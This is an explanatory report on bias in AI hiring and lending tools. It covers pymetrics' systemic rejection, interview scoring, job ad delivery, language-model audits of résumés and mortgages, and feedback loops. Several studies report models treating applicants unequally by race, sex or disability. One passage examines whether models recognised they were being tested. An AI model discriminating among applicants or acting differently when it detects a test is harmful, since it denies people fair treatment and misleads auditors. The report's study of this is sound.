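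The researchers had no measure of job performance. They could find adverse impact without one, but they couldn't tell whether the models rejected Black applicants who would have done well, or whether an employer could defend its model as job-related. They also couldn't establish what caused the gaps. The choice of employees used to train the models, the games themselves and differences in who applied for each job could all have contributed. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*).

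### Rejected everywhere

Someone who fails to impress one employer can usually hope for a fresh judgment from the next. Pymetrics, however, keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for every application in that time. Bommasani and colleagues therefore looked for "systemic rejection", meaning that an applicant gets no recommendation for any of the positions they apply to. If the decisions were independent, the chance of this after k applications would be

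(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

where each s is the selection rate for one of the positions. With the average rejection rate of 41.8%, an applicant would fail four times out of four about 3% of the time. In fact, 10% of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions got no recommendation. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% got none, while the same rough calculation gives about 0.02%. The researchers' own baseline, which uses the actual selection rate for each position, was also below the observed figure for every number of applications. But only 522 people applied to ten positions, so that 4% is about 21 people, and 84% of all applicants applied just once.

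Different employers sometimes used the same model, which gave an applicant the same score at each. This explains little of the pattern, because very few people applied to two employers that shared a model. More often, different models probably gave similar weight to the same game results.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed a matched-application audit that Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published in 2022. The economists had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, varying signs of race, sex, age and other traits, and recorded which applications led an employer to get in touch. In their data, applicants heard from no employer about as often as independent decisions would predict. With four applications, for example, 28.9% heard from none, compared with an expected 33.3%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics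 data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and his coauthors designed their invented applicants' résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in quality, and employers who judge them separately will still tend to reject the same weak ones. Suppose half of all applicants have a 20% chance of rejection at every employer and the other half a 64% chance. The average is 42%, about the same as at pymetrics, but 8.5% of applicants would be rejected by four employers in a row even if the employers shared no software. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality, so they can't separate this effect from the effect of sharing a vendor.

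The researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models. But nobody applies for every job, so a person could still be rejected from all the jobs they apply for. In a simulation where people applied more widely, but only to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had applied for, each person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

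*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared algorithm doesn't have to shut anyone out. If several firms use the same ranking and hire in turn, each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate, so someone the first firm passed over may be at the top of the list when the third firm hires. The argument doesn't work for a fixed cutoff, because an applicant who scores 0.45 stays below a cutoff of 0.5 no matter how many higher-scoring candidates have found jobs.

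### The same interviews, scored by software and by recruiters

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judgments of the same applicants, which the pymetrics data don't allow. They advertised three real technology jobs in the United States, and 1,019 applicants recorded answers to five standard questions. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool scored the answers on the same criteria. The tool reads only transcripts and was trained on more than 125,000 interviews rated by human experts.

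Although it was trained on human ratings, one hiring tool scored women 0.19 standard deviations higher than human recruiters did, and underrepresented minorities, who were mostly Black or Hispanic, 0.21 higher. The difference carried over to the shortlists.

| Group | Share of people interviewed | Share of recruiters' top 25% | Share of the tool's top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 37.1% | 51.9% |
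| Underrepresented minorities | 32% | 30.3% | 37.4% |

The recruiters shortlisted men at a higher rate than women, while the tool did the reverse, with a larger gap. These shares imply that women's impact ratio was about 0.85 on the recruiters' shortlist and that men's was about 0.64 on the tool's, well below the four-fifths threshold. Whether the tool's gap is unfair to men depends on whether women gave better answers.

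Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later to find out whether the tool's scores or the recruiters' scores were more informative. Applicants the tool scored one standard deviation higher were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role. The recruiters' scores added almost no information once the researchers accounted for the tool's scores. The tool's scores were about equally informative for men and women, and for minorities and others.

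This is weak evidence that the tool picked up real differences. Its scores explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and finding a job doesn't show that someone does it well. Most Fortune 100 companies used this interview platform at the time, so some applicants may have found work partly because the same tool had scored them highly elsewhere.

The recruiters could also see or hear the applicants, while the tool had only their words, so the experiment can't show whether software is fairer than people or whether recruiters would have produced a similar shortlist from transcripts. It also included only four recruiters.

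Only 40% of the applicants invited to a recorded interview completed it, compared with 68% of those invited to a live online interview. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, although men and women were equally likely to continue when there was no interview. An employer that adopts both recorded interviews and AI scoring may therefore lose more women than men at the interview stage, then favor women at the scoring stage.

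### Asking the questions and overriding the answers

Software can also interview applicants while people decide whom to hire. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested this in a field experiment with applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, described in *Voice AI in Firms*. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, reports that the experiment's main comparison covers 53,660 applications.

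Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% got a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 17% more likely to be hired and still employed after a month. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the productivity of the people hired did not fall.

In a survey, 3.30% of applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% in the human group. The lower rate is encouraging, but the survey measured how applicants felt about the interview, so it doesn't show whether recruiters were more likely to treat equally able men and women equally when deciding whom to hire.

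Bo Cowgill let an algorithm override human decisions in an earlier field experiment, which he described in a 2020 paper on résumé screening. Jabarian and Henkel report that this affected how often candidates accepted jobs and how productive they were. Avery and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that algorithms may improve the quality and diversity of hiring. However, Bommasani and colleagues point to a 2024 study of a large company by Moa Bursell and Lambros Roumbanis, in which people who used algorithmic recommendations made more discriminatory judgments than people did on their own. A tool's effect can therefore depend on whether it replaces a recruiter's decision or only informs it.

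### Who sees the job advertisement

Impact ratios cover only the people who apply, but software also influences who hears about a job. As the earlier Facebook experiments showed, an ad platform selects which members of an audience see an ad. A single ad that reaches mostly men proves little about the platform's algorithm, because women may cost more to reach or be online less often.

*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) describes how researchers isolate the effect of a platform's algorithm on who sees an ad. They run two ads at the same time for the same audience, such as one for a job mostly held by men and one for a job mostly held by women. Prices and browsing habits affect both ads equally, so the algorithm must be responsible for any difference in who sees them. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and coauthors introduced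 this method in 2019 and found that Facebook's delivery of job and housing ads was skewed by sex and race even when advertisers targeted everyone equally. A later study found that differences in qualifications did not explain the skew in job ads. After the US Justice Department sued, Meta agreed in 2022 to introduce a system that reduces such skew, and extended it to job ads in 2023.

In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook's algorithm had mainly shown women ads for "typically female professions", Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The institute said Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm to prevent this. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the institute treated this as indirect discrimination,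 which resembles disparate impact in US law. The French rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion in October. Meta rejected that ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

### Is the software more biased than the people?

Stanford HAI claims in its summary of the pymetrics study that hiring tools "increase racial bias". The study can't establish an increase, because it has no record of whom the 156 employers would have chosen without the software. Kline and his coauthors' audit isn't a clear substitute for that record. Bommasani and colleagues mention that it found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, less than the 10.62% in their own study.

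But the two percentages measure different things. In the audit, the applicants were equally qualified by design, so even a small consistent gap was evidence that an employer discriminated. In the pymetrics data, the applicants may have differed in ways relevant to the job, and a position failed only if the impact ratio was below 0.8. Human recruiters could have done better or worse than pymetrics on that test.

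The experiment by Avery and colleagues compares people and software most directly, because both judged the same interviews. Relative to the recruiters, the tool reduced and even reversed the disadvantage of women and minorities. But the experiment covered only one tool, three kinds of job and four recruiters, and Bursell and Roumbanis found the opposite where people made the decisions with algorithmic advice. The evidence doesn't support a general claim about whether hiring software amplifies or reduces human discrimination.

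Software can also make discrimination worse for individuals without widening the gap between groups. Suppose four recruiters at different companies each wrongly reject a random 30% of the qualified applicants from one group. About 0.8% of the qualified applicants who apply to all four will be rejected every time. If the companies instead share a model that always rejects the same 30%, that share rises to 30%, even though each company's impact ratio stays the same.

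## Do language models discriminate when they judge applicants?

Pymetrics trained a separate model for each job on data from people who already did it. A general-purpose language model doesn't need that data, so an employer or lender can give it an application with a written instruction and get an answer at once. Researchers usually test these models with matched applications that differ only in a sign of group membership. The results conflict. An early test found a strong preference for white names, while many newer models slightly favour women and Black applicants for jobs. Some small models treat mortgage applications from minority neighbourhoods worse, and a careful test of five recent models found no reliable difference.

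### Ranking résumés and asking for decisions

Employers can screen résumés with a language model in two ways. One is to rank the résumés by how close their embeddings are to the job description's. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two lists of numbers, and the result is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction. Suppose each document had only two numbers and the job description was (3, 4). A résumé at (5, 12) would score 63/65, or about 0.97, and a résumé at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96. If changing the applicant's name moved a résumé from the first point to the second, its score would fall by about 0.01, which could be enough to drop it from a shortlist. The calculation doesn't separate qualifications from the rest of the text, so a name can affect the ranking like any other word.

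In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested whether three embedding models favoured some groups when ranking résumés (*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, 2025). They put 80 names, 20 each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, on 554 résumés and compared them with 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. For each job, they took the 10% of résumés that a model placed closest to the description and checked whether any group was overrepresented. The rankings favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. They favoured men's names in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. In direct comparisons with white men's names, the rankings never favoured Black men's names.

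These percentages are shares of tests, so they don't show how large the gap was in each one. The models may also have ranked familiar names higher, whatever race they suggested. To reflect the US population, the researchers chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. Familiarity can't explain all the results, because the Black women's names were about as common as the Black men's, and the rankings still favoured the women's in two-thirds of tests.

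The other way to judge applicants with a language model is to give a chat model the job description and a résumé and ask for a score, a yes or no, or a choice between candidates. Developers first train a chat model to predict text (pre-training), then train it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, including discriminatory ones (post-training). Post-training can change how the model responds to race or sex, and it can overcorrect, so that the model favors groups it would otherwise have disadvantaged.

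### Choosing between two candidates

The broadest test of chat models in hiring comes from Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*. It covers 29 models and 177 occupations, which account for nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, the researchers generated 100 fictional candidates and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of male or female, white or Black, and disabled or not. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two résumés. The two candidates always differed in qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effect of each trait:

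log(odds of choosing the first candidate) = β × difference in trait + effects of qualifications and order

The 20 post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. At that rate, when a man and a woman are equally qualified, the woman is chosen about 53 times out of 100 and the man 47. The models chose Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. All 20 models favoured women and all but two favoured Black candidates, but some favoured disabled candidates while others favoured non-disabled ones.

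Wang and colleagues compare the women's advantage to a year of extra education, which these models weighted much less than a year of work experience. By the same estimates, being a woman helped an applicant less than three extra months of experience would.

The researchers then compared the models with human employers, using a review of 169 matched-application experiments from several countries. They averaged separate estimates for each model, which gives 9% for Black candidates instead of the pooled figure of 8%.

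| Candidates compared | Language models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|
| Women, relative to men | 13% more often | 4% more often |
| Black, relative to white | 9% more often | 32% less often |
| Disabled, relative to non-disabled | 6% less often | 41% less often |

By this comparison, the models reverse racial discrimination, reduce discrimination against disabled people and increase the preference for women. But the two columns measure different things, because employers decided whether to respond to an application, while the models had to pick one of two. The models also read an explicit statement of each candidate's sex, race and disability near the top of the résumé, which real résumés seldom include. In Kline and his coauthors' audit of large US companies, the penalty for Black applicants was about 9%, far below the 32% used here. With the lower figure, the models still reverse racial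 discrimination, but the gap between employers and models is much smaller.

### What post-training changed

For ten of the chat models, Wang and colleagues could also test the version from before post-training. They report that post-training amplified the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and worsened the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. The table gives these effects in log odds, alongside the effects of two of the qualifications for comparison.

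| Effect on the choice | Before post-training | After post-training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 396% |
| Being Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 413% |
| Being disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 352% |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 326% |

Before post-training, the models barely responded to anything in the résumés, and the regression explained essentially none of their choices. Post-training raised the weight on every qualification the researchers measured by 235% to 352%, so much of the growth in the demographic effects may have come from the models starting to do the task. If a recruiter makes three-quarters of her decisions by coin toss and the rest by a slightly biased rule, then switches to using the rule for all of them, every effect in her decisions roughly quadruples even though the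 rule hasn't changed.

Dividing each demographic effect by the effect of a year's experience removes most of this problem. Being a woman was worth 3.3 months of experience before post-training and 3.8 months after. Being Black was worth 2.4 months before and 2.9 after. The penalty for being disabled fell from 4.4 months to 2.6. Comparing the effects with other qualifications gives different figures, but the two advantages still grew modestly and the disability penalty still shrank.

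The larger percentages still correctly describe what happens when two equally qualified people compete, because experience then favors neither of them. They are a poor guide to whether an employer should worry about post-training, since no employer could sensibly hire with a model that ignores qualifications. The comparison does show that most of the preference for women and Black candidates appears during post-training.

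To find out why disability differs, Wang and colleagues examined the post-training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish all of that data. Among 110,295 examples about safety, 4.6% mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This imbalance is a plausible explanation, but the researchers didn't test it by retraining a model on more balanced examples.

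### Interest rates and mortgage approvals

Tests of lending have more often found worse treatment of minority applicants. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) asked five openly available models, current in July 2024, what interest rate to offer otherwise identical Black and white applicants. In the simplest version, the models received only a credit score and the applicant's race. A fuller version used 197 simulated mortgage applications that included details such as income, debts and loan size. The last version replaced race with the applicant's university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where less than 1% of students are Black.

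The table gives the average extra interest for Black applicants in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

| Model | Credit score and race | Full application and race | Full application and university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B version | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B version | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

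With a full application, all five models charged Black applicants more on average. The largest gap, 32 basis points, would add about $900 to the first year's interest on the average loan of $285,000. That gap is well above the 6.5 basis points that an earlier study found in real mortgages after adjusting for similar facts. Giving Command R more financial information switched it from charging Black applicants almost a full percentage point less to charging them more. The university comparison is harder to interpret because Howard and Brigham Young also differ in religion, location and much else.

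Cook and Kazinnik call their set-up a worst case and acknowledge that lenders don't normally let a language model set rates by itself. They also forced the models to answer with a number, so the models couldn't refuse.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found almost no racial gap in approvals when they gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that signalled race by name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. Its decisions differed within 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

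The researchers then examined the numbers that the model computes on the way to its answer. The average difference between the Black-name and white-name versions grew through most of the model's layers, then shrank sharply in the last. When they strengthened this difference and put it back into the model, nearly all approvals of white-name applicants became denials. The reverse change had little effect. In a second model, Qwen 2.5, the reverse change had the larger effect. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect on decisions.

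So a model can contain information about race that could affect a loan decision but doesn't in ordinary use. Tripathy and Buckmann argue that testing only a model's outputs is not enough, because new instructions or a little further training can bring out the bias. That is a reasonable concern for a bank that plans to modify a model. But the reversed decisions aren't evidence that the unmodified model discriminates, because the signal that reversed them was many times stronger than the one the names produced.

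### The reasons for a denial

A model can also approve two groups at the same rate but give different reasons for its refusals. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, started with 8,373 real mortgage applications that US lenders had denied in 2023, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made a second version of each by replacing the neighbourhood's details with those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. Four small open models approved or denied each version and chose their reasons from the nine standard codes that lenders report to the government.

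Under the basic instructions, Llama 3.1 denied the minority-neighbourhood versions 12.0 percentage points more often on average. The gap was 8.8 points for a version of Llama adapted to finance, 4.1 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.6 for Mistral. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 denied 54.7% of the applications, compared with 34.0% of their counterparts.

Mistral looks almost fair by this measure, but the reasons it gave for denials differed by neighbourhood. Among the New York applications it denied in both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the Hispanic neighbourhoods and 2.56 for the white ones. It cited "Other" in 51.3% of the denials for Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% of those for white ones. An applicant who is told that her debts are too high can pay some off or dispute the figure, but one who is told "Other" doesn't know what to change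 or dispute. The finance model also cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in several states, although no application contained any credit history.

Telling the models to be fair had mixed results. An instruction to ignore the neighbourhood reduced Llama 3.1's average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6 but raised Qwen's from 4.1 to 4.6. When Agarwal and colleagues told Qwen to comply with fair-lending law, its gap rose to 6.8 points. Under the same instruction, the extra use of "Other" for minority neighbourhoods became more widespread across the four models.

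The test made it easy for a model to discriminate. Each application stated the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood, so the model didn't need to infer it. The applications also left out credit scores and savings, which a real underwriter would have. Without these, the models may have relied more heavily on the neighbourhood. The researchers also didn't use the prompt format each model was trained on, which could have weakened the anti-bias instructions in particular. A lender would be more likely to use a larger model than these.

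### A test that found no reliable difference

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) is the most direct challenge to all these findings. It tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients. Names were the only sign of race or sex. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants at a time. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

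A result like this is informative only if the test could have detected a gap. For shortlisting, the racial gap was 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error rules out a gap above about half a percentage point. The ratings slightly favoured Black applicants, by 0.047 points on the five-point scale, or 0.04 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, an employer who interviewed the top 10% of white applicants would interview about 10.7% of Black applicants using the same cutoff. In the job rankings, the data rule out even a small penalty for Black applicants. The loan and medical rankings were less precise, so a small penalty there could have gone undetected.

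Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether the models detected that they were being tested. When four copies of one application differed only in names that suggested race, the models ranked them equal every time. When shown the request again and asked what it was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They gave the same ties and the same explanation when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the results don't show that the models ranked the applicants equally because they detected a test. A tie is also the correct answer for four otherwise identical applications, so these rankings can't show whether a model has a hidden preference.

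To disguise the test, the researchers mixed the names among applicants with different qualifications. When asked an open question about these requests, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time. When asked a multiple-choice question, they chose that answer 70% of the time, but they also chose it for 74% of requests that contained no racial comparison, so the list of options probably suggested it. All the ranking results come from the disguised requests, so it is unlikely that the models produced them by behaving well because they recognised a test.

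The order in which applicants were listed had an estimated effect at least as large as that of their race or sex. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking on average.

### Why the tests disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for real US job postings, testing each model on 24,024 pairs of applicants, one with a Black name and one with a white name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often, and men 1.92 points more often than women. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear racial gap. One of those four, GPT-5.4 mini from March 2026, also showed no clear gap between men and women.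 The study included only one model from 2023, so it can't establish that models of that generation generally favoured white names and men, but it shows that a result from an old model is a poor guide to a new one.

The results also depend on whether a model is asked to choose a candidate or estimate a salary. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, cites a 2024 study in which two models preferred women when choosing among candidates but assigned them lower salaries. One possible reason is that estimating a salary is closer to predicting what people earn, and models' training text reflects a world where men earn more.

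Keita and colleagues also changed more than names, describing people with words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions. In a smaller test with identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Male-coded descriptions raised it in every case. When an audit changes all these cues together, researchers can't attribute the gap to sex alone, although real résumés may well combine the cues.

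Different signals of the same race can lead to opposite conclusions about a model's bias. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and legal rights. They signalled race through a name, dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. In 32.4% of cases, a single cue gave a racial gap in the opposite direction from most cues, and for gender this happened in 22.6% of cases.

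Models often don't connect a name with a race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify the user's race, it recognised Black users 99.3% of the time if the prompt stated their race, but only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from names, depending on the list used. This may help explain why stated traits had a clear effect on the models that Wang and colleagues tested, while names had almost none in Vohra and Ravikiran's study. A name can also affect a score for reasons unrelated to race. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model scored an underqualified applicant lower with any name than with none, whether the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or white person. A tester who compared only Black names with the nameless résumé would have mistaken this for racial discrimination.

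The format of the question may also change the answer. Lukk gave 14 models requests for charitable aid and found that they favoured minorities when rating one request at a time but penalised some groups when ranking requests side by side. When the models divided $10,000 among several requests, the racial gap averaged $36 if the requests differed only in the names and $121 if they also described different situations. Vohra and Ravikiran tested for the same reversal in hiring and lending and didn't find it. However, they let their models declare ties, which may have removed part of the effect.

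Adding realistic detail to a prompt can reveal differences in how a language model treats groups of applicants. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the prompts included realistic hiring context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black and female candidates.

Some apparent gaps between groups are noise, because a model can give different answers to the same request. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, recommend measuring how often this happens and using several names for each group. If 8% of decisions change when an identical file is resubmitted, a test in which 8% change with the applicant's name is not evidence that the name affected the decisions.

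### What matched applications leave out

Matched applications isolate a model's response to a sign of race or sex, but real applicants also differ in other ways. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 10 of the men and 40 of the women have taken a career break. A model rejects everyone with a break and accepts everyone else. Swapping the names changes no decision, so the model passes a matched test. Yet it accepts 90% of the men and 60% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.67. A model could prefer female names in a matched test and still select a smaller share of the women than of the men among real applicants.

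Removing names wouldn't be enough to prevent discrimination, since language models can often infer an applicant's background or sex from the rest of a résumé. None of these tests can show whether rejected applicants would have done the job well or repaid the loan, because the applicants are invented or what happened to them later is unknown.

Companies also rarely use a language model alone with a one-paragraph prompt. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models typically predict credit risk from tables of financial data less well than established methods do, so a lender is more likely to use one to extract information from documents and pass it to another model. A test that finds a model's yes-or-no decisions fair doesn't show that the information it extracts is equally accurate for every group. In hiring, a recruiter may make the final choice and might not follow the software's advice.

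Researchers would need records of actual recommendations, like those pymetrics supplied, to find out how these systems treat real applicants. Wilson and Caliskan point out that hiring systems are often proprietary, so outside researchers have to simulate them with models they can download.

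## What happens when a model's decisions shape the next round of data?

Banks and employers retrain their models on new records, but those records depend on whom the previous model accepted, so an error can outlast the data that caused it. Errors can also persist because applicants who expect rejection change their behavior, or because staff who work with a model pick up its bias.

### A belief that no evidence corrects

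Suppose a lender has made only 20 loans to people in group B, and 9 of them repaid. It estimates that 45% of the group repays, but the true rate is 60%. The lender approves only applicants whose chance of repaying is above 50%, and it has no information that distinguishes one member of group B from another, so it rejects them all. When it retrains its model a year later, it has no new loans to group B to learn from, so its estimate is still 45%. The estimate will stay there for as long as the lender keeps rejecting everyone in the group.

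The lender's bad luck was not extraordinary. With a true rate of 60%, about one lender in eight would see 9 or fewer of its first 20 borrowers repay. If the lender had instead believed that 60% of Bs repaid when only 45% did, it would have lent to them, lost money and found out. Only estimates that are too high get corrected this way, so chance errors end up working against groups with few records, even if nobody dislikes them.

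Suppose the lender accepts 5% of B applicants at random. If 1,000 apply in a year, it makes 50 loans, and about 30 of these borrowers repay. Together with the old records, that makes 39 loans repaid out of 70, or 56%, and the lender starts accepting the group. Fewer of the 50 might repay by chance, but the estimate has about an 84% chance of passing 50% after one year and a 96% chance after two.

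The experiment costs the lender little. A cut-off of 50% implies that a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, say 10. If the lender's belief had been right, the 50 loans would have lost about 50 in total. Since the true repayment rate is 60%, they earn about 100, and lending to all 1,000 applicants would earn about 2,000 a year. The harm to applicants is larger, because the lender still refuses 950 people in the first year, 570 of whom would have repaid.

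The 5% must be chosen at random. If a loan officer picked the 50 most promising applicants, their repayment rate would be higher than the whole group's, as in Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal.

### Guessing what rejected applicants would have done

Many lenders would rather not make loans they expect to lose money on, so credit scoring researchers have tried to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid. This is called reject inference. In its simplest form, a model trained on accepted borrowers scores the rejected applicants, and the lender labels each one "repaid" or "defaulted" depending on whether the score passes a threshold. The lender then trains a new model on all applicants, both accepted and rejected.

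In the example, this would make the lender's estimate for the Bs much worse. All 1,000 score 45%, below the 50% threshold, so the lender would record 1,000 defaults that never happened, and its estimate would fall below 1%. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues warn in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) that this kind of labelling can spread the first model's errors. Another method gives extra weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants, but it can't help if the lender has accepted nobody like them.

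Kozodoi and colleagues developed a more careful method, which labels only some of the rejected applicants and uses separate models for labelling and scoring. They could test it properly because, unlike most earlier studies, they had data on loans that a lender had approved at random. The method brought a modest improvement. They also found that testing such methods only on previously accepted borrowers gives misleading results.

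They had more success with a method for estimating how well a model would perform on all applicants, including those the lender would normally reject. Using these estimates to decide how many people to accept raised profits by about 8%. These results are about accuracy and profit, so they don't show how much such corrections would narrow gaps between groups.

### How patrols can run away

The lender's estimate gets stuck, but in some loops the error grows. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved this for a simplified version of software that decides where to send police. Each day an officer visits one of two neighbourhoods, and the chance of choosing a neighbourhood equals its share of the crimes on record. If the officer finds a crime there, it goes on the record.

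Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to neighbourhood A and 11% of visits to neighbourhood B. If b is B's share of the existing records, then

B's share of new records = 11b / (11b + 10(1 − b))

A fair split would give B 52.4% of the visits, because it has 11/21 of the crime. But when B gets 52.4% of the visits, it supplies 54.8% of the new records, and when it gets 60%, it supplies 62.3%. B's share of the new records is always higher than its share of the old ones, so its share of visits keeps rising until nearly every patrol goes there. If the two crime rates are equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting records, and the software never detects that the rates are equal.

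Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations based on estimated drug use in Oakland. For the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents, a fair split would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the first, but the simplified model eventually sent all of them there. PredPol, a commercial program, didn't settle on the fair split either. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the distortion in the simplified model but didn't remove it.

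They propose discarding some of the crimes that officers find, in proportion to how often officers patrol each area. If officers spend 90% of their days in A and 10% in B, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. In the simulations, patrols then moved close to the correct split.

Ensign and colleagues mention lending and hiring as similar problems, but only some of their assumptions carry over. The main one does, because a bank observes repayment only on loans it makes, just as the officer finds crime only where he goes. Credit files partially substitute for residents' reports, since they may show whether a rejected applicant repaid another lender. They help less if every lender refuses the same people, just as many employers using the same vendor can all reject the same applicants.

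The assumption about counting doesn't fit lending well. The policing software counts crimes without dividing by the number of visits, but a lender normally divides repayments by loans, so it wouldn't judge group A safer merely because it had lent to more people in that group. A hiring tool that learns to recognise current staff, like the one from pymetrics, is closer to the policing case. If an employer retrains the tool on people it helped select, each hire adds another example of the same kind.

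The officer chooses at random, so the neglected neighbourhood still gets occasional visits, which produce some records to adjust. Because the lender's cut-off is strict, the lender with the 45% estimate gets no new records from group B, and no adjustment can make up for the missing data.

### Trying less familiar candidates

An employer can explore more selectively than by accepting people at random. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this with 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large US company. They trained two models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then had each choose whom to interview from those that arrived between January 2018 and April 2019. The standard model picked the people most likely to be hired if interviewed. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

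score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

Uncertainty is higher for applicants whose features are unusual in the training data. For example, someone with a predicted chance of 30% and an uncertainty of 2 points scores about 34, while someone with a predicted chance of 25% and an uncertainty of 6 points scores about 37 and gets the interview.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
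|---|---|---|
| Company recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models were far better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. The standard model more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic, while the exploring model more than doubled it. Both also selected more women than the recruiters did. When the exploring model had no access to race, ethnicity or gender, 14% of the applicants it chose were still Black or Hispanic, and the hiring rate fell only slightly.

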